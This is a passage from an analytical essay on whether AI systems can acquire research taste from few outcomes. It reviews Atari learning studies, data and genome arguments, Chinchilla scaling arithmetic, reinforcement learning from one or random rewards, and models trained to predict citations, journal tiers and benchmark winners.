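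Blurring the birds and fish in Frostbite did not measurably hurt players' performance, although drawing objects as plain blocks had more than doubled the time players took in Dubey and colleagues' game. The difference is probably due to the games themselves. A player who sees a key and a door can work out what to do, but recognizing a bird in Frostbite doesn't help her predict that it will push her backwards.

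Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built an agent with general priors about games. It assumes that a game contains several kinds of object, that contact between them has regular effects, and that the game can be won or lost. It searches for the rules that best explain what it observes, and deliberately brings objects together when it can't predict the result. On 79 of 90 simple games, its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's. A standard deep reinforcement learning system was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67 of the games.

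With ten kinds of object, the agent's assumptions still allow about 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games. If all of these were equally likely, the agent would need about 125 bits to identify the right one. A few wins and losses can't supply that much information, so the agent has to learn mainly from what happens when objects touch.

The agent also had a lot of help. *Building AIs that learn and think like people* objects that the agent's makers hard-coded much of its knowledge and tuned the agent to their own games. The agent received a description of the objects instead of an image, and it expressed its guesses in the same language that defined the games, so the right answer was always among its possible guesses. The result shows how powerful a suitable prior is, but not how a machine would acquire one.

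Machines have since passed the human scores, at first by playing for much longer. *Agent57* (2020) beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) reports scores many times higher than human scores on many games after a billion frames, or about 4,600 hours of play.

More recent systems need much less experience. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes EfficientZero V2, which played each game for about two hours, roughly as long as the human tester had practised. It learns a model of the game, uses that model to plan, and revisits old experience as the model improves. Its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline, which is evidence that better learning methods can close much of the gap without human priors. But it still does badly at some games with rare rewards and long sequences of actions, which are more like research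 than the games it wins.

### Words heard and tokens read

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that people learn more efficiently than AI systems. He starts by estimating that a person who takes in 2,000 words an hour will have heard or read about 200 million words by adulthood. The most advanced models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is 50,000 times as much at 10 trillion tokens, and a million times as much at 200 trillion.

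Patel allows that what people see, hear and touch might raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, while *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that this sensory data could match or exceed a model's training data. But people who are born blind are just as intelligent as others. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, commented under the essay that sight probably accounts for more than 99% of the sensory data a brain receives. If so, the amount of data can't be what makes people intelligent. The kind of data may still matter, since a blind child learns about objects and causes by touching things.

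Patel's other argument leaves out childhood and compares pretrained models with educated adults. An adult can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, he says, whereas AI companies pay hundreds of experts to demonstrate each skill to the models. Doctoral students are closer to this case, since they also start with an education. However, Patel infers how much data models need from how much companies buy. Companies may be buying many examples to make models reliable for thousands of customers, even if a few would give basic competence.

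Byrnes similarly argues that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, let it spend the equivalent of 18 years on games, videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author replied that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 would have perhaps a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person, given about two years of varied driving, which is still far more practice than a teenager gets.

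### What fits in a genome

One reply to Patel is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining over hundreds of millions of years. He answers that the genome is too small to store a trained network. His figure of 3 gigabytes is too high because it assumes a byte for each of the genome's 3 billion letters, and a letter with four possible values needs only two bits. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) puts the limit at about 1 gigabyte.

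Zador, a neuroscientist, compares this with the information needed to list the brain's connections. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so the full list would take

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits at two bits per letter, roughly 600,000 times too few. Patel concludes that evolution more likely supplied good settings for learning and good internal goals, and that people acquire the equivalent of a model's trained parameters during their lives.

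Zador draws a different conclusion from the same numbers. He thinks most animal behaviour is innate. For example, deer mice of one species dig burrows like those of their biological parents even when mothers of another species raise them. He thinks the genome can produce such complicated skills without listing every connection in the brain because it contains compact rules for wiring it. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes the genome as a lossy compression of the brain's wiring, which may preserve simple patterns that are useful in many situations.

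Zador also thinks inborn structure and learning work together. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but each rat has to learn its own map. Evolution may similarly have given people a readiness to look for objects, causes and other people's intentions, but no knowledge of machine learning. The genome argument rules out a stored copy of an educated brain, but not inborn structure that makes education much faster.

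### Would a larger model need less data?

Patel also considers whether the brain learns from less data because it is larger. He estimates that it has about 100 trillion connections, compared with about 5 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) for a leading AI model. Larger models need less data to reach the same level, but he calculates that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less.

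The calculation uses the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could remove. The other two terms are the extra error from having too few parameters and too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α as 0.34 and β as 0.28.

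The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. If a developer makes the model 1% larger and uses 1% less data, the cost stays the same, the parameter term falls by α% and the data term rises by β%. At the best split these two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The parameter term is therefore 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term, and the two together are 1.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model has no parameter term. It can reach the same total error with a smaller amount of data, D′, that makes the data term 1.82 times as large:

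B/D′^β = 1.82 × B/D^β

D/D′ = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel's figure of about ten is right. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fit had stopped too early. It estimated α as 0.3478 and β as 0.3658, which gives a saving of about 7.1 times. Patel is also right that other plausible constants wouldn't change the conclusion. If the exponents were equal, both would have to be as low as 0.1 for an infinitely large model to need 1,000 times less data.

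By the original law, a model with 20 times as many parameters, the advantage Patel attributes to the brain, would need only about 4.5 times less data. The reduction is larger if the starting model is too small for its data. If the starting model was trained on ten times the best number of tokens for its size, an infinitely large model would need about 29 times less data, which is still far short of a gap of 50,000 times or more.

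The calculation assumes that the law holds far outside the range of the experiments behind it, which used models with 70 million to about 16 billion parameters. A brain with 100 trillion connections that takes in 200 million words gets two words per million connections. The formula already fits badly for models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had much higher errors than other models trained with similar amounts of compute. If that pattern continues, the true saving is even smaller than 8.5 times.

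The law also describes only one family of models and training methods, so it can't be used to predict what a different method would achieve. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on the same total amount of new text. Developers have usually had plenty of new text, so they had little reason to look for methods that need less.

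### Whether poor sample efficiency will hold AI research back

A developer may not care how much data a model needs, because the model is trained once for all of its copies. Suppose a model needs 10,000 times as much practice as a person to learn a task. If a million copies then do that task, the practice per copy is a hundredth of what one person needs.

This works if the practice is available. Ten thousand times a researcher's 30 outcomes would be 300,000 finished projects, each with its own experiments. Copies of a model could work on them at the same time, but they would need enough computers, and a developer would still have to wait for any result that depends on what other researchers do later.

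Byrnes and Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about how much this matters in an online exchange. Byrnes gave the example of an AI system running a restaurant. People who expect language models to do such jobs, he wrote, imagine collecting emails and files from successful owners or building a simulated restaurant for training. No human owner learns that way, and the approach can be slow, expensive or impossible if the right data doesn't exist. He also thought the phrase "sample efficiency" was misleading, because people often do things nobody has done before and so have no examples.

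Greenblatt agreed that the two ways of learning differ but didn't expect the difference to change the pace of AI progress much. He thought people would also benefit from making their own training data, especially if one person could learn a skill and then share it with many copies of themselves. He expected later systems to match people without this preparation. Byrnes agreed that the difference would hardly matter if collecting the data were always quick, cheap and possible. Their disagreement therefore depends partly on the task, and research taste is one of the harder cases because few people record the decisions behind their projects.

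Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) takes a position between theirs. It predicts that AI systems will still be less sample efficient than people when they first match a company's human researchers, but will make up for it with speed, numbers and knowledge. It also notes that there is plenty of data on programming but much less that demonstrates research taste.

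Forethought adds that models understand current methods partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs that use them. If an AI system invents a very different method, its successors won't have that material. They could be worse than human researchers at using the new method, even if they were better at using the old one. Forethought expects this to slow AI research without stopping it, since AI systems could write their own training material or find learning methods that need less. Nobody has yet tested this forecast on a method that AI systems invented and people never wrote about.

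### A prior for thirty projects

Suppose a complete strategy for choosing projects consists of 40 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to avoid problems that other groups have already tried. If all the strategies were equally likely at first, identifying the right one would take 40 bits of information. Thirty outcomes that match a project's merit 70% of the time provide at most 3.6 bits, as calculated earlier, so about 36 bits would have to come from somewhere else.

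Much of that knowledge would be about what to look at. Players in the video game did better when they could see which parts of the screen were objects, and a researcher needs to know which features of a project tend to matter. She also needs to know which projects are alike so that she can apply lessons from one to another. Papers and textbooks contain a lot of this knowledge, so pretraining could plausibly supply it.

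To diagnose a failed project, she would also need to know how often each kind of idea fails and what the common causes of failure look like in a plot or an error message. Models learn some of this in pretraining, because people discuss bugs in public, but developers would need records of abandoned projects to teach them the rest.

Finally, the prior must be weak enough for evidence to correct it. Suppose a researcher thinks the wrong strategy is 20 times as likely to be right as the correct one. If the two strategies disagree about only six of her 30 projects, and outcomes match merit 70% of the time, the results will typically shift the odds about eightfold towards the correct strategy. She will still favour the wrong one, much as the players went straight to the princess. If a model has learned from published successes to predict that most new methods will work, 30 projects of its own might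 not be enough to correct it.

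## What language models learn from very few rewards

A developer can give identical copies of a pretrained model different rewards and compare the results, or give the same rewards to an earlier version of the model, trained on less text. Nobody can do this with a person, because her prior can't be reset and her career can't be run again. Researchers have run experiments like these on models to find out how few rewarded examples a model needs to become good at something, and how much of the skill it already had. Most of the experiments use mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers.

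### One problem and two million attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the stored answer and 0 otherwise. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on five other problem sets.

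| Training | MATH-500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Best single problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Two problems | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 problems | 73.6% | 35.9% |
| 1,209 problems, with a reward for any readable answer | 65.0% | 28.7% |

The choice of problem mattered little. Wang and colleagues trained a model on each of 14 problems separately, and 12 of them raised its MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points. The other two helped less, because one had a wrong stored answer and the other was too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward.

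People had to supply the correct answer to only one problem, but the model received many rewards for its attempts to solve it. It made 1,024 attempts in each training step, each with its own reward, and training ran for up to 2,000 steps, or about two million attempts. The model was solving the problem almost every time before step 100, after roughly 100,000 attempts, and its test scores kept rising after that. A researcher who finishes three projects a year would need over 30,000 years to see 100,000 outcomes.

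The model could also work out most of the solution before training. One of the most effective problems asks how fast the wind must blow to put a certain pressure on a sail. The untrained model usually got every step right except the last, the cube root of 2048, and 58% of its attempts gave 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. The stored answer was slightly wrong, at 12.8, but training still worked. The model's scores rose in every branch of mathematics on the test, including number theory, which a slightly wrong cube root can't have taught the model much about.

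Much of the improvement had little to do with mathematics. Up to 40% of the untrained model's responses ended in repetition, which could keep it from reaching a final answer. Rewarding any response with a readable final answer, right or wrong, was alone enough to produce about three quarters of the gain on MATH-500 and three fifths of the average gain (last row of the table).

Wang and colleagues also put the sail problem in the prompt of a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along with a solution the model had written. Its MATH-500 score rose from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training, close to the 79.2% it reached after reinforcement learning on the same problem. Training one of Meta's Llama models on the sail problem raised its six-test average only from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training it on all 1,209 problems raised the average only to 19.8%.

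### A thousand worked solutions

Supervised learning can also work with few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a larger Qwen model on 1,000 questions with written reasoning, which they chose for difficulty, diversity and quality. On competition mathematics, the model beat o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, by up to 27%. They also lengthened the model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised its score on one competition from 50% to 57%. *LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning* (2025) also studies training on a small curated set. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the *s1* result that a pretrained model already has a latent ability to reason.

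The result doesn't quite prove that, because a thousand worked solutions carry far more information than a thousand rewards. Each solution shows the model every step, and some may show methods the model didn't already have. Worked solutions are more like a mentor's demonstrations than the outcomes of a researcher's projects.

### Rewards that say nothing about the answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, which can't teach a model any mathematics, yet its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding only wrong answers raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct ones raised it by 29.1.

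They traced part of the effect to the model's habit of writing Python code while reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, about 65% of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with any of the rewards, about 90% or more did. If both kinds of answer had stayed as accurate as before, a rise to 90% would have raised overall accuracy by only about 8 percentage points, so the answers must also have improved in other ways.

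With random rewards, the other model families that Shao and colleagues tried, Llama and OLMo (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI), improved very little or got worse. Training on one problem also often failed outside the Qwen family. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that papers of this kind compare trained models with a weak starting score. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the same model without that training when it is given a few worked examples in its prompt. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly notes that the Qwen mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt formatting.

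Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on the MATH-500 test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Qwen's rate fell to zero on a newer test. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards still produced steady gains on these, but random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

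But memorisation can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* also used newly generated arithmetic problems, and it trained versions of OLMo that the developers had saved at different points in the model's original training. The table shows the average change in accuracy after 500 steps.

| Text read before the rewards | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
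| 3.9 trillion tokens | +79.5 points | +4.3 points |
| 5 billion more tokens, from a more selective mixture | Not compared here | +26.8 points |

The gain in the last row came from four of the eight runs and didn't last. Across twelve versions from this later stage, random rewards raised accuracy by more than 10 points in only three and lowered it in some.

The first two rows are more useful for the argument from human researchers. The same training on correct answers barely improved a model that had previously been trained on little text, but raised the version trained on more text from 2.5% to 82% on average. Earlier test scores didn't show which models would improve. Two versions of OLMo that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, so a model that seems to lack a skill can still be able to learn it easily.

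Researchers still disagree about why random rewards work. *Spurious Rewards*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, attributed the effect to a cap on how much one update can change the probability of a word. With a cap of 20%, a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but a word at 85% can rise to 100%. Random increases and decreases then no longer cancel out, and the model's existing habits grow stronger. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists this explanation alongside memorisation and the general strength of the model, and leaves the question open.

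### Sharpening or new ability

If random rewards can improve a model, the model may also be learning less from correct rewards than it appears to. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable problems can add new abilities or does little beyond elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has.

Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

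1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the easier one 30% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | Over 99% | 50% |

The trained model scores nearly three times as high on a single attempt, but the untrained model can solve more problems if someone checks enough of its answers.

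Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. With 128 attempts at each problem on one mathematics test, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after it. Nearly all the problems a model could solve after training were ones it could already solve before. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the untrained model's success. Yue and colleagues read its answers to 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions did let a model solve new problems.

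The training method itself makes new abilities hard to acquire. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt in the group fails, because none is better than average. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new reasoning therefore provide no signal. It proposes training on a planned sequence of problems, called a curriculum, to remedy this. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that success depends on whether the model is already likely enough to produce the desired behaviour.

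Longer or better-targeted training may get around the limit. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the ProRL project reported lasting gains in what a model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but a plateau on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some problems that a model had failed 256 times became solvable, but as training continued, problems the model could no longer solve offset more and more of this gain. Some changes in both directions would happen by chance, since a model with a 1 in 500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. Chance doesn't easily explain the paper's finding that training only on the problems with the lowest success rate raised pass@256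 above its original level on difficult tests.

Researchers who look inside the models disagree too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were near zero early in reinforcement learning and then grew steadily, and presented them as direct evidence of new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed what a model wrote but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. Both could be right, because they measured different things.

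*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (November 2026) tries to reconcile the two sides. It found that a model's internal representations hardly change during this kind of training, so the model mostly gets better at easy problems. Training on hard problems can extend what the model can solve, but it also makes the model forget some easy ones. When the model forgets a lot, the forgetting hides what it gained, which would explain why different tests gave opposite answers. As of late 2026, there is good evidence that ordinary training mostly sharpens existing abilities and some evidence that it can add new ones, though how much it can add is still unknown.

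For research taste, sharpening might be enough. A program can find the one right answer among a model's 256 attempts at a mathematics problem, but no program can pick out the one excellent project among 256 proposals. A researcher who tried three a year would need 85 years to try them all. A model that learned to put the excellent project among its first two or three suggestions would have gained much of what people mean by taste, even if it could have written the same proposal before.

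### Whether research taste is latent

These experiments show that a learner that already has most of a skill can improve a lot with very little new information. This makes it more plausible that human researchers rely on a rich prior, but it doesn't show that people learn taste this way.

Nobody seems to have tested whether research taste is latent in a pretrained model. It might be, because a model trained on reviews, textbooks and arguments about failed experiments has had to predict many verdicts on research. But its training data lacks much of the relevant evidence, such as most records of abandoned projects. A single worked example in the prompt greatly improved the Qwen model's mathematics, whereas examples of safety researchers' preferences didn't reliably help models that were much stronger, perhaps because the preferences were inconsistent.

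Pass@*k* can't settle the question if the test is a choice between two ideas, because a model that guesses at random will pick the better idea at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. A better test would follow the OLMo experiment. Researchers could take versions of one model from different stages of pretraining, reward each for judging the same 30 projects, and then test them on thousands of pairs of ideas from unrelated fields. If taste is latent, the versions with more pretraining should improve much more, even if all of them started near chance. The pairs would have to be newer than the model's training data, or it might have memorized the results.

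### Problems that are slow to check

Even if taste is latent in the model, 30 outcomes might not bring it out. That is 3% of the rewards in one of Wang and colleagues' training steps. Because the results of finished projects are already known, a developer could ask a model to judge the same 30 projects thousands of times, much as Wang and colleagues reused their one problem. But if the model learns by carrying out its own projects, each reward requires a new project.

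Training could also improve the mathematics models without improving their reasoning, for example by getting them to finish their answers. A model that already gives a clear verdict on a research proposal has no similar problem to fix. Training on mathematics also helped only modestly with other subjects. Training on the best single mathematics problem raised a model's score on a set of harder school science questions from 30.2% to 33.4%. The survey that discusses ProRL reports that reasoning learned on checkable problems helps much less with general questions.

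Errors in the rewards are probably a bigger obstacle. Wang and colleagues replaced 60% of the stored answers in the set of 1,209 problems with random wrong ones, and the MATH-500 score fell only from 73.6% to 71.8%. A model rarely produces a random wrong answer, so it rarely earns a reward for one. But when they trained on the sail problem with a wrong stored answer of 4, which the model sometimes gave by itself, it learned to give that answer. Its MATH-500 score reached only 57.0%, compared with 64.4% when the stored answer was a number it would never have guessed.

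Errors in research outcomes are often guessable. Reviewers may favour fashionable topics or complicated methods, and a model can discover those preferences as easily as it discovered the answer 4. If acceptance is the reward, a few dozen outcomes could bring out a skill at pleasing reviewers that the model also learned in pretraining.

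## Models trained to judge research from thousands of outcomes

A developer who wants a model with research taste can train it on more than a few dozen outcomes. Journals, citation databases and benchmark leaderboards record how other people's projects turned out, and a model can train on far more of these records than anyone could read. Several teams tried this in 2026 and their models improved, but it is less clear what the models learned and how much of it they already knew.

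### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, started with 2.1 million papers posted online through 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, because citation counts vary by field and grow with time. They kept a pair only if the less cited paper had at least eight fewer citations than the other and at least 30% fewer. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

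In training, a language model reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers in a pair, writes out its reasoning and predicts which paper has more citations. It makes eight attempts at each pair, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. GRPO, described earlier, then makes the better attempts more likely. One pass through all the pairs produces about 5.8 million rewards. Tong and colleagues call the trained model Scientific Judge.

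They tested it on 1,000 new pairs with wider citation gaps, of at least 32 citations and at least 50%. As in the test by Wen and colleagues, the model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows results for several sizes of Qwen model, including results from a separate test on papers from 2025.

| Model and test | Before training | After training |
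|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| 30 billion, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| 30 billion, papers from September to December 2025 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| 4 billion, main test | 58.1% | 77.3% |
| 1.5 billion, main test | 5.3% | 61.9% |

Training on computer science papers alone also helped in other fields. In physics, for example, the 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 64.4% to 70.9%.

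The judge reads abstracts of finished papers, which usually describe the results. Its task is therefore closer to reviewing a paper than to choosing a project, which researchers have to do before they have results.

### What the judge already knew

Before this training, the 30-billion-parameter model was right in both orders on 697 of the 1,000 pairs, so a good deal of the judgement came from pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had none of this training, scored 81.6%, 11 pairs behind the trained judge. That gap is too small to show that either is better, and GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science.

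The scoring rule may also exaggerate the gains from training. Suppose a model recognises the more cited paper in 60% of pairs and picks whichever comes first in the rest, so it scores 60%. If training only teaches it to stick to one random choice in each remaining pair, whatever the order, it will get half of those right and score 80% without having learned anything about research. The 1.5-billion-parameter model must have started out choosing mostly by position, since its initial score of 5.3% is far below that of random guessing.

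The untrained 30-billion-parameter model failed on 30.3% of the pairs. If it failed on all of them because its answer changed with the order of the papers, then picking the same paper in both orders, even at random, would raise its score to about 85%, more than the judge's 82.7%. It was probably wrong in both orders on some of them, in which case training also taught it something about papers, but the 13-point gain doesn't show how much.

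The models might also have memorized which papers became famous. Most papers in the main test had been online for years before the models' release, so pretraining text may have mentioned their success. Memorization can't explain the results on the 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, because the 30-billion-parameter model came out that July. It did almost as well on those pairs as on older papers.

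An older model with 32 billion parameters, released in September 2024, scored 81.5% on the main test after the same training but 73.9% on papers from 2025. Memorization may have raised its score on the main test, or its training data may have included too little about the topics that became popular in 2025. The newer model didn't have this second disadvantage, since the last papers in its test appeared within five months of its release. Its training data could have covered what researchers were excited about without including the papers themselves. Tong and colleagues report scores for GPT-5.4 only on the main test, so memorization could also account for some of its 81.6%.

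### What thirty pairs would do

Tong and colleagues report that accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training pairs. Suppose this held from the first pair to the last. The 30-billion-parameter model gained 13 points from 720,341 pairs, so from 30 pairs it would gain

13 × log 30 / log 720,341 ≈ 3.3 points.

It would reach about 73%. On a test of 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is almost as large as this gain.

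Even 3.3 points is probably too high an estimate for a single pass through 30 pairs, which produce 240 attempts, enough for at most two updates to the model. The curve also follows one long training run, so its early part shows a model that has barely changed. A developer with only 30 pairs could reuse them many times, as Wang and colleagues did with their one mathematics problem. The model might learn more from them that way, but the curve can't show whether it would.

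More data didn't always help. The older 32-billion-parameter model scored 81.8% overall after training on only the 75,530 computer science pairs and 81.5% after training on all 720,341 pairs. The newer 30-billion-parameter model improved from 76.4% to 82.7% when the other fields were added. A much smaller number of pairs might have been enough for the older model, but 75,530 is still far more than 30.

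Human researchers are supposed to acquire taste from a few dozen outcomes, whereas this model began with most of the skill and then received hundreds of thousands of labels. Tong and colleagues give no human scores for their pairs, so we can't tell whether an experienced researcher would do better than the model did before this training.

### Learning from journals

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations as a training signal. Citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. Reviewers also can't see them when deciding whether to accept a paper. Gong and colleagues used the journal's decision instead. In each of eight social sciences, experts sorted journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". An automated procedure reduced each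 article to a short pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results or names. The model had to predict the tier from the pitch.

The models were trained by supervised learning on 2,094 to 5,593 labelled pitches per field. Guessing would score 25%, and the best trained model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology). Untrained models, including leading commercial ones, scored close to 30%. Training for all eight fields cost about $80 in fees and took about 72 hours on a single processor.

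A second test in management research suggests that pretraining did teach the models something about which research is good, though these scores show almost no sign of it. In that test, the models only had to pick the better of two pitches, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Right tier of four | Better of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, untrained | About 25% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, untrained | 38.8% | 77.3% |
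| GPT-4.1, trained on 4,479 pitches | 55.0% | 84.3% |

The untrained models ranked pitches fairly well but were poor at placing the boundaries between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 commercial models never used the lowest one. Training taught the models the boundaries and improved their ordering by about eight points. A few labelled examples might be enough to correct a model that puts everything in one tier, but Gong and colleagues don't report testing this.

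Unlike the forecasting studies described earlier, this one also compared people with different amounts of experience. On average, 48 journal editors and editorial board members put 36.2% of the management pitches in the right tier, compared with 31.7% for 174 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. When Gong and colleagues took majority votes from groups of equal size, the two panels did equally well. Career stage did not predict who would be right, and neither did familiarity with the topic or confidence.

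If researchers learned taste from their outcomes, the editors should have been clearly better than the students. The test may have been unfair to the editors, since they agreed moderately well on the order of the pitches but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places. They also had no methods or results to judge, and nobody had shown them thousands of pitches labelled by tier. A fairer test would compare editors and students on pairs of pitches.

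What the models learned was partly specific to the field and years of their training data. GPT-4.1 trained on management averaged 37.9% in the other seven fields. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on new ones, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. The model trained on older articles also rated too many pitches as exceptional. These results fit Sourbut's expectation that taste becomes less useful as a field changes, although the older training set was also smaller.

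### Forecasting which method wins

A benchmark score measures whether a method works more directly than citations or journal tiers, which record what other people thought of the work. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected results from public leaderboards in language processing, where researchers post scores on the same test. An AI model described each method without its name or results. Mule and colleagues then formed 11,488 pairs of methods scored on the same benchmark, leaving out pairs with close scores, and set aside 869 pairs for testing.

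After supervised training, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters chose the winner regardless of which description came first 77.1% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so 61.1% of the time without this training. Both models received only the benchmark's goal and the two descriptions, so the task is similar to the one Wen and colleagues gave to 25 researchers. On the pairs Wen and colleagues built, the best of the small models scored 67.5%. Mule and colleagues compare this with 51.4% for an untrained system based on GPT-4.1, but the version Wen and colleagues trained scored 77% on a similar set.

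The small model may have learned to pick the newer method, which usually wins because methods generally improve over time. The descriptions carried no dates, but a reader who knows the field can guess a method's age from the techniques it uses. The table divides the test by which method was newer.

| Pairs | Number | Trained model right |
|---|---|---|
| Newer method won | 482 | 84.9% |
| Older method won | 185 | 69.7% |
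| Both from the same year | 202 | 65.4% |

Always picking the newer method would give the right answer on 72% of the pairs from different years, while the model was right on 81%. The model therefore learned more than this rule, since it was often right when the older method won. But a researcher choosing between two ideas today faces the kind of pair in the last row, where age doesn't help and the model was least accurate.

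The model also did much worse outside language processing. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. Guessing at random once per pair, and keeping that answer when the order was reversed, would score 50%. On the 52 pairs in which both papers came from 2025, the best small model got 30 right and GPT-5 got 25, but 52 pairs are too few to show a difference.

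### Pleasing the judge

Predicting citations is useful to a developer only if citations track something valuable. Simkin's argument that scientists copy most of their citations from other papers' reference lists suggests that citation counts depend heavily on visibility. Tong and colleagues' results also suggest this. They tested the judge on pairs of papers that differed greatly in online attention, measured by mentions in news stories, blogs and social media. Although the 30-billion-parameter judge had trained only on citations, it picked the paper with more attention 86.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before training. Attention and scientific value may go together, but training on citations doesn't teach a model to separate them.

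The judge never saw the authors' names, and it also improved on 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer scientist in the same quarter, so it was not simply recognising famous people. Some of the difference between one scientist's papers, which the *Q* model of scientific careers treats as luck, therefore seems to be predictable from a title and an abstract. The predictable part could be the quality of the idea or the popularity of the topic.

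Tong and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. The model reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and writes eight titles and abstracts for possible follow-up studies. The judge compares every idea with the other seven, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, so an idea that beats five of the seven gets 0.71. Training used 4,000 papers as starting points.

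Tong and colleagues had three commercial models predict which idea would be cited more, and took the majority vote. The vote favored the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas over those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the rewards came from a judge not trained on citations, the figure was still 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the 720,341 pairs.

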